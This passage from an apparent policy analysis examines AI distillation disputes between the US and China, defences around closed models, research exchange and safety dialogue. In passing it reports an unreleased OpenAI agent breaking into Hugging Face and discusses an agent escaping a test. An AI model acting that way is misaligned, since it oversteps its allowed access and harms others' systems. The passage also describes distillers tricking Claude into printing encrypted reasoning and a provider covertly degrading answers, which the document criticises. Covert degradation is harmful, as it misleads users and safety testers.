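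Restrictions on American models can make Chinese ones more attractive. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that limiting access to the most advanced American models increased companies' interest in open ones. A company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June had good reason to want a model that nobody could withdraw.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants the government to punish fraud but not distillation itself. In Fedasiuk (2026), *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, he responds to people who bring up Anthropic's settlement with authors. He argues that those authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and get paid, but no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic. He also shares Just Security's worry that free copies undercut American companies.

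He proposes that CAISI or another independent body first learn to verify the companies' accusations. The government would then sanction laboratories for running networks of fake accounts, regardless of how good their models are. It would also require AI services to disclose which base model they use and where they process customers' data.

Fedasiuk treats a model's behaviour across millions of answers as a trade secret, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks such a claim is very unlikely to succeed under current law. It also warns that the idea of theft has no limit if it covers every breach of a company's terms. Fraudulent access is a firmer legal basis for sanctions, and it is enough to support Fedasiuk's proposal.

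His disclosure label would give customers useful information at low cost, but someone has to decide how far back in a model's development it should go. Thinking Machines' Inkling was trained on Kimi's answers but didn't use Kimi as its base, so a label naming only the base model would omit Kimi.

In *America's NIMBY Problem*, Sobolik proposes responding to Kimi by fully enforcing chip controls and barring Chinese labs from American cloud services. These measures would slow the development of the next Chinese model without taking existing ones away from American researchers.

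### Can a security argument pay for openness?

Security claims can also help open research by attracting money to it. Fedasiuk wants Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing power and data. He would reserve part of the programme for open-weight models. He also suggests that the Pentagon promise to buy services built on American open models, much as its early orders supported the semiconductor industry.

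The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. An official task force estimated that the full research resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, not counting any addition for open models. Legislators who would not spend that much on academic computing for its own sake might spend it to compete with Moonshot.

A restriction on Chinese models could undermine this effort. Nvidia's Nemotron models, among the main American alternatives, were distilled in large part from Chinese ones, so a rule against every model derived from distillation would restrict them too.

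### Defences around closed models

Outside researchers can see only what a closed model's owner shows them, and owners now show less. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude 4 customers receive a summary of the model's reasoning. Google's Gemini used to display its reasoning, which early research on reasoning models drew on. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Google probably began hiding it for fear of distillation.

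Companies also check who their customers are. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with an official identity document before using some of its models through the API. Fedasiuk thinks companies should do more of this before they ask for sanctions, because a company that wants the government to treat its outputs as strategic assets should guard them as such. Independent researchers, especially those in countries the company does not serve, have more difficulty passing these checks than established laboratories do.

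Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer defence against distillation. At each turn of a conversation with Claude, the customer's software resends everything so far, including Claude's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print this reasoning by changing an earlier message. The API now returns an error if anything before the reasoning has been changed. This check applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but on several slightly older models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August.

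Anthropic acknowledges that honest customers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them or change the tools Claude can use, and it offers other ways to do both. Customers can also remove the affected reasoning and continue, but Claude then answers without access to it.

This could complicate some safety experiments. Suppose Claude deletes a file it should have kept, and a researcher wants to know whether one misleading message caused the mistake. The natural test is to correct that message, leave the rest of the conversation unchanged and see what Claude does. But correcting the message now also removes Claude's earlier reasoning, so either change could explain a different result. The researcher can restart from the corrected message, but the conversation may then go differently.

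If the anonymous account of Z.AI's delay is right, defences like these slow copying. How much they hinder research is harder to measure, because researchers rarely report the experiments they could not run.

### How an accurate detector can flag mostly honest users

The false alarms that Toner warned about can exceed the correct ones even with a very accurate detector, because honest customers far outnumber distillers.

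The following numbers are invented for illustration. A company has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest users. The chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

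or less than 9 percent. A lower error rate helps a great deal:

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Number of honest users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are distillers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9,990 | 9 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 999 | 49 percent |
| 0.01 percent | about 100 | 90 percent |

Safety researchers would probably be wrongly flagged more often than the average customer. A team measuring whether a model can write malware or plan an experiment on a virus may send the same kind of repetitive, narrow prompts that Anthropic associates with distillation. If 2,000 of the million accounts belonged to such teams and the detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of them, 200 would be affected, even with an error rate of 1 percent across all honest users.

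A company can reduce these errors by requiring several independent signs before it acts, or by having a person review each case. The harm also depends on what happens to a flagged account, because a researcher who gets a refusal can complain or use another model, but may never find out about a deliberately worse answer.

### Answers that get worse without warning

Anthropic tried hidden limits of this kind in June. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, said that the model would give weaker help with building frontier AI and that users would not be told. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods, which included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

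The covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 drew fierce criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball's complaint of "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that academics could no longer test the model reliably. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that he could not trust Fable to help him build models. The limits affected a low share of traffic, but this was little comfort because they applied mainly to people who build and study AI systems.

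Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible within two days. It now sends flagged requests to an older model and notifies the user. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Fable's visible filters did cause false alarms at first. When a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the system switched to the weaker model.

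This episode was only partly about China. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company worried about speeding up other AI developers who might lack adequate safeguards, a safety argument that applies to developers in any country. Lambert suspected that Anthropic was protecting its lead. Fable's separate distillation filter was visible from the start.

In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, three months after Anthropic apologised for using a similar method. There is a good argument for doing this secretly. A distiller who is refused knows to change the prompt or open another account, whereas slightly worse answers can spoil a training set before anyone notices. But according to the same advisory, Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for spotting such countermeasures. A graduate student with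 a few thousand answers and nothing to compare them with probably has no such system, so altered answers might mislead honest researchers more often than the companies they are meant for.

The error could lead a safety tester to underestimate how dangerous a model is. Suppose a model can complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but the provider mistakes the tester for a distiller and weakens a third of the answers, so that only 30 percent of those succeed. The tester will then measure a success rate of 50 percent.

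Companies could exempt vetted researchers, but they would then be choosing who may examine their products. A better rule would be to block or visibly downgrade suspicious requests, and to use hidden changes only after strong evidence that an account belongs to a distiller. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, takes the threat seriously but warns that a badly drafted law could criminalise ordinary academic benchmarking.

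### Scientists in two camps

Joint AI research by Chinese and American scientists began to decline before the distillation dispute. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports a study by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that collaboration between the two countries in AI peaked in 2019. That was three years before the first major chip controls and more than five years before OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying.

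Earlier security policies are more likely causes. In 2018 the first Trump administration launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. In 2020 the administration barred graduate students with ties to China's military-civil fusion programme. The number of Chinese students in all subjects in the United States fell from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 277,000 in 2023–24. The pandemic accounts for part of that fall, and China's universities also improved.

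American and Chinese scientists can avoid one another even when no rule requires it. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, two of China's best.

#### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, briefly appeared to exclude many Chinese companies. Its new handbook said it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, and linked to a government search tool that covers many kinds of restriction. The rule would have excluded Huawei, SenseTime and the chipmaker SMIC, among others.

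Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage unless the sanctions rule changed. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported a boycott by the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists.

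The organisers withdrew the rule after four days. NeurIPS (2026) said the list it had linked to covered far more than the law required, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. It welcomed papers from "all compliant institutions", as in earlier years. The Transmitter confirmed that the organisers had replaced that list with a narrower one. American law thus lets the conference review work from most Chinese companies under trade restrictions, but not from anyone on the narrower list. The engineering society IEEE made a similar mistake in 2019, when it stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It reversed the decision within days.

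The exclusion came from an organisation that went too far in trying to comply with sanctions, although no official had called NeurIPS a security problem. This fits the Paris School's view that routine administration can securitize an issue. Even after the correction, CAST refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists, and some Chinese researchers feared that submitting one would hurt their careers. By then, Chinese security politics was also restricting research exchange.

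Both countries have much to lose from the boycott. In 2025, China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. This year's conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and its author list will give a first measure of the boycott.

#### What the companies stopped publishing

The leading American laboratories were already publishing less before the distillation dispute. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its position. Security claims give companies another reason for secrecy, but commercial motives alone would probably have led to much of it.

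### Which secrets protect anyone?

Some secrecy makes AI safer. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a published description of a filter may help people bypass it. General calls for more openness do not address these concerns.

Toner offers a more useful distinction. The trade secrets that companies most need to protect are the weights, the methods and data they used for training, and the designs of their chips. The public and governments mainly need other information:

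- what tests show about a model's abilities and dangers
- what goals a company trains its models to pursue
- why the company thinks its safeguards are good enough
- how far AI is already speeding up the company's own research
- what employees report when they see a danger.

Toner argues that the information that would help a rival build a model overlaps very little with the information outside researchers need about how it behaves, so companies should not use the first as an excuse for withholding the second. Anthropic's Fable 5 system card supports her argument. It describes the training data in a few paragraphs, then covers tests and safeguards in about 300 pages. Outside researchers can learn a good deal from it about how Fable behaves without it giving a rival much help in building the model.

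The distinction is less clear for a test that reveals exactly how a model helps with a weapon, or for the details of a distillation detector. Toner proposes varying who gets the information. Companies can give sensitive test results to the government, or let an independent auditor examine them on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could also measure how often a distillation detector flags honest researchers, and the company could publish that rate without revealing how the detector works.

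## Does the security framing help or hinder international cooperation on safety?

Officials who learn of a dangerous weakness in an AI model have good reason to tell rival governments if they see AI chiefly as a danger to humanity, a framing called macrosecuritization. A model that escapes human control or helps terrorists make a pathogen could kill people in any country. But if the officials see a rival's AI as a danger to their own nation, they have good reason to keep quiet, since the rival could use the information to improve its models or attack theirs.

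American officials acted on both views in September 2026. On the 8th, three security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents.

### Do governments mean the same thing by "safety"?

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) argues that governments use the same words for different things. This is one explanation for weak cooperation, and it has little to do with rivalry. Guo and Zhang collected official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and turned each set into a network of terms. The texts included the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

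To decide which terms belong together, they moved a 15-word window along the texts and counted how often two terms fell inside it. They scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here *p(x)* is the share of windows that contain term *x*, and *p(x,y)* is the share that contain both terms. A pair scores 1 if the terms always appear together and 0 if they do so only as often as chance would predict. Guo and Zhang also measured how many other terms each term connects to, and which terms have the best-connected neighbours.

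| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | conformity assessment, notified body | education, employment | generated content, labelling |
| Terms closest to "safety" | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

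Guo and Zhang infer that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as a service that must not disturb social order. They call this difference "structural incommensurability" and think it would obstruct coordination even between governments that sincerely wanted it.

The American result rests on little evidence. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, about as many as a single use of a word produces, so each probably occurs just once in the American texts. The European link is much better supported, since "health" appears in 975 windows and "safety" appears in 715 of those. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so part of the American material describes a policy the government has dropped. Some of the apparent fusion of safety and security in China may come from the language,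 because *anquan* means both.

Saad Siddiqui and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They examined more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages and found considerable overlap in concerns about reliability and transparency. Differences in what terms mean probably make it hard for governments to recognise one another's certificates or merge their rules, but they are a smaller obstacle to a narrow agreement. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing published nearly identical sentences setting up a dialogue, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

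### How China made AI a security matter

Chinese officials had presented AI as a security matter well before the distillation dispute. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called the technology a new focus of international competition and set a goal of leading the world in it by 2030. Jinghan Zeng, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), argued that the central government used security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng thought this language worked partly because of the Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power and old anxieties about technology. Chinese schoolchildren learn that their country lost wars to better-armed foreign powers in the nineteenth century because it had fallen behind.

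In Zeng's account, the audience for the security claim was largely domestic, and Beijing wanted that audience to invest in AI and build it. A one-party government needs provincial officials and private companies to put money and effort into its priorities, but it has little need to ask for the emergency powers that the Copenhagen School associates with security claims.

China also restricts the movement of technology and people. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they would reveal confidential information. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company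 with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, complied with Chinese export rules. All three actions came before the detailed distillation accusations of February 2026, and nothing in the public record ties them to that dispute.

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. China's strongest leverage is probably its control of rare earths. It suspended a set of rare-earth export controls in October 2025 as part of a trade truce, which the two governments have since extended to 10 January 2027. Both therefore have a reason to avoid new penalties before then.

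#### What China proposes instead

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

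These proposals suit China's interests because many developing countries want cheap AI and Chinese companies supply it. They could also make AI safer, since the summits and institutes described below include few poor countries. The Trump administration rejects the whole approach. Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

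Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives the most developed Chinese reading of American policy in her April 2026 commentary, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She argues that Washington has shifted its focus from ethical risks and algorithmic harm to strategic competition and control. She thinks American companies have become gatekeepers that are still businesses but also partly instruments of policy. In her view, developing countries then have to choose between joining an American system with American rules and building their own at great expense. She warns that "excessive securitisation" will split the world into blocs and complicate cooperation, even as it makes talks on military AI more urgent.

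Much of this fits the events of 2026, when Anthropic and the Commerce Department both decided which foreigners could use Claude. But Xiao says little about whether the accusations of copying are true, and treats distillation mainly as a common technique with an unclear legal status. She also describes China's policy as balancing development and risk, and does not ask whether China's own limits on technology have the effects she criticises in American ones.

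### Safety institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included evaluating the AI of "adversaries" and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick also complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

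The international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Chinese research organisations formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. In December 2025 the international network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

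Renaming a safety institute does not necessarily change its work. Five months after its renaming, the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under human control, with Canada's institute among its partners. CAISI and the British institute still test models together, and in 2026 they examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A security focus can therefore strengthen cooperation among allies while directing some of it at a rival.

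OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation about two weeks before the British renaming, but Kyle's announcement did not give this as a reason. DeepSeek's success may have contributed to Lutnick's concern with foreign models, but his announcement mentioned hidden back doors and foreign influence, not distillation.

### What the summits agreed

The United States and China have both attended all four of the main AI summits, but they have not always supported the final statement.

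| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Attended without signing |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable AI models. It was the closest governments have come to accepting AI as a danger to humanity, though it committed them to little beyond research and further meetings.

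In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian governments. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text contained too little on national security. The New Delhi declaration was easy to endorse because it was voluntary and dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits.

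The distillation dispute does not explain this record. The Paris refusals came soon after the first accusations against DeepSeek, but neither government gave copying as its reason. The United States and China endorsed the New Delhi text nine days after OpenAI's letter to Congress and two days before Anthropic published its figures.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI risk under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi have since agreed to more, at least formally.

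Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, three weeks after Kratsios accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale copying. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed his memorandum and sanctions over Iran among several recent disputes, but the visit went ahead. Fudan University (2026) concluded that the meeting had helped put AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

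In July Asia Times expected frontier AI risk and intellectual property to top the agenda for the leaders' September meeting in Washington. It also reported that some Chinese commentators suspected the United States wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing wanted to discuss them.

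China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Treasury secretary and a trade negotiator were therefore handling what they had called national security events in their own proposal. This arrangement has advantages because the trade officials meet often and already have other business to settle. But the AI talks could suffer if a tariff dispute interrupts the trade consultations.

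#### The agreement and its gaps

At the White House that week, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House statement did not define "incident". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its new rule on Chinese use of chips abroad. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on the 19th, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes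 them holding hands and hugging briefly.

Trump and Xi differed in public over AI rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

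The day after, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker, since a person could order an operation and leave weapons to choose their own targets. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. The governments have not published a text, so it is unclear exactly what they promised.

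Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting describes a separate session of the dialogue, though one was due by the end of November under the September agreement. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Distillation has probably been a topic in these contacts, and American commerce officials raised it in Chengdu in July. But no public document shows that it delayed or ended any of them. The September passage on the dialogue, Bessent's speech as reported, and China's account of Shenzhen all omit distillation. The officials may have wanted to protect a fragile truce, or they may have thought copying was a matter for other departments. Either way, the most public accusations of the year did not prevent the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term.

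### Talks between scientists

Unofficial exchanges also continued after governments began treating AI as a security issue. Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for verifiable limits on AI behaviour. Earlier that year, researchers from both countries helped write the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out technical problems they could work on together despite competing elsewhere. Experts nominated by China contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, although the US government withheld its support.

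Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that in October 2026 experts at Brookings discussed practical ways to run the new government dialogue.

There is no documented case of the distillation dispute stopping one of these series of meetings. But published statements come only from meetings that took place, and a scientist who quietly declines an invitation leaves no record. Joint Chinese and American AI papers have declined since 2019, which suggests that those who still attend may be unusually willing to take the risk or unusually well protected.

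### Does threat language destroy trust?

Critics of the security framing think it damages the exchanges that safety work depends on. Suppose a Chinese company discovers that criminals have used its model to break into hospitals. If it tells American officials, they can warn other hospitals, but they could also quote the report in an advisory as proof that Chinese models are dangerous. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing. An American company would have similar doubts about telling Beijing that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test, since Chinese hackers might try to reproduce the escape.

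In the interview where Bessent praised the agreement on military AI, he also called for an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Both statements may be right, but a Chinese official hearing them would still have to wonder whether Washington wanted help in making Chinese models safer or a reason to keep them out of the market.

The opposing argument is that trust is a poor guide to when governments cooperate, because they make agreements with enemies, the countries that can hurt them. On this view, an official who plays down the danger to sound friendly removes the main reason for making a deal. The incident alerts offer some support for this, since Bessent proposed them less than two weeks after the security agencies' accusations. Stanciuc quotes him saying that more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very important.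 In his November speech, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding.

The kind of danger officials have in mind also matters. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. He still agreed to the channel. So far, worries about attacks and misunderstandings between the two states seem to have done more to persuade Washington to talk than fear of a shared danger to humanity, which helps explain why the results are narrow. Each government wants to hear about an incident that might hurt it, but neither has agreed to slow down or let the other inspect anything.

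### The nuclear comparison

The best evidence that enemies can cooperate comes from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union each regarded the other's weapons as a mortal threat. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis nearly led them into war. By the following August they had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. They still did not trust each other, but both feared war, and they chose measures that required little trust. Treaties that cut whole classes of weapons and allowed on-site inspections came only in the 1980s.

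An early attempt at nuclear cooperation failed. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve an American monopoly. The failure fits Nathan Sears's argument about great-power rivalry. China could raise a similar objection to any AI agreement that calls for Chinese restraint but leaves American chip controls in place.

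AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear bomb could do, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a larger disaster. Private companies own most of the leading models and earn money from them. Compliance is also harder to verify. The 1972 arms agreements relied on satellites that could count missile silos, and barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. Satellites cannot count copies of a model or show whether it has safeguards. They can find large data centres more easily, so governments could probably check a limit on computing power more easily than a promise about how a model behaves.

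These differences weaken the comparison, but it still gives good reason to expect that rivals can agree on hotlines and warnings while still competing. It gives much less reason to expect early agreement on limits. It also suggests that leaders may wait for a frightening near miss before acting, which is a bad plan if the first serious accident might be very large.

### What can rivals share safely?

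Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) studies how the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union. A general idea, such as fitting a warhead with a lock that needs a code, is easy to pass on in a speech or a paper. Complex systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers seldom write down, so engineers from both countries have to work together closely. This takes trust and gives each side more chances to learn the other's secrets. Threat language may therefore greatly hinder the sharing of complex systems while doing little harm to the sharing of general ideas.

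*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, considers whether joint safety research would speed up dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. It concludes that methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, may be suitable areas for cooperation.

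Two governments can agree that developers should test a model for biological risks before release, and on how the results should reach senior officials, without sharing the test questions. The questions are more sensitive because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen shows which steps are hard. Some safety methods also make models more useful. A technique that gets an agent to follow instructions more reliably would help an army as well as a hospital. Methods for detecting distillation are a particularly poor subject for joint work between the United States and China, since the companies accused of distilling could learn how to avoid detection.

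The testing practices that Bessent hopes to exchange are close to what Bucknall and his co-authors recommend. An incident alert can also leave out much of the detail. When an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, a short notice could have described the kind of systems it attacked and whether anyone had stopped it, without explaining how OpenAI trained the agent.

It is unclear whether such a notice would have been required, because the governments have not published a threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Either side can also refuse to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In the title of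 their post *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) advise that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Officials could start by exchanging test alerts and reports of minor incidents, so that they already know each other when one side has to report a serious accident.

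## Does the security framing weaken or strengthen safety rules at home?

A government that sees AI as a race against a dangerous rival has a reason to drop rules that slow its own companies, but if it sees the models themselves as dangerous, it has a reason to test them, whoever built them. American politicians have cited national security for both purposes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban. By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let federal officials block dangerous models.

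### The argument that it weakens them

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In its strict form, the belief is that every month gained in the race benefits national security more than oversight could by removing any risk, so governments should win first and regulate later.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds that companies encouraged this belief in the proposals they sent the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that state AI rules could hurt competitiveness and "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on security grounds. Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid AI deployment,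 but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly.

In these documents, companies link national security to requests for lighter rules, especially at the state level, but there is no evidence in them that the requests changed policy. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order two months earlier, and his administration had already called the order's requirements a threat to American technological leadership.

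Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if the lead will last, the rules cause enough delay to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away.

On the first, Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on that site fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. Some of the evidence is out of date, because the American lead grew again later in 2025 on the index SCSP used. But Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months, which fits Abiri's broader claim that leads last months, not decades.

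The distillation accusations support Abiri's argument. A company that says rivals copy its models within months can hardly promise that moving a little faster will give it a lasting lead. The companies would reply that the government should stop the copying so that the lead lasts longer.

Abiri's argument about delay relies largely on evidence from other industries. Emission standards did not ruin carmakers, and research on environmental rules has generally found small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is imperfect because emission standards bind every carmaker that sells in a market, but an American testing rule does not bind a laboratory that publishes its weights in Beijing. The length of the delay also matters. If the American lead is seven months, or about 30 weeks, a two-week test before release would use up about 7 percent of it, while a six-month licensing queue would use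 up most of it.

Abiri expects deregulation to harm security, first through worse cyberattacks and disinformation, then through wider access to biological weapons, and eventually through systems that nobody can control. Rivals soon acquire the same abilities, so each country's haste endangers every country. Abiri concedes that even a one-year lead might justify deregulation if the lead brought a decisive advantage. CNAS thinks a lead that short could be decisive once AI speeds up AI research.

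The argument works well against a blanket rule that speed comes first, but few officials would defend the rule in those words. It does not settle which safety rules are worth the delay they cause.

China's experience is also evidence against the idea that any regulation makes a country lose the AI race. In its 2023 rules on generative AI, China dropped a plan to license every service but kept security assessments and strict content controls, and Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American companies while following them. However, many of these controls protect the Communist Party's control over speech, so they are weak evidence about how much testing for biological risks would slow companies down.

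### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race lowers safety standards for AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

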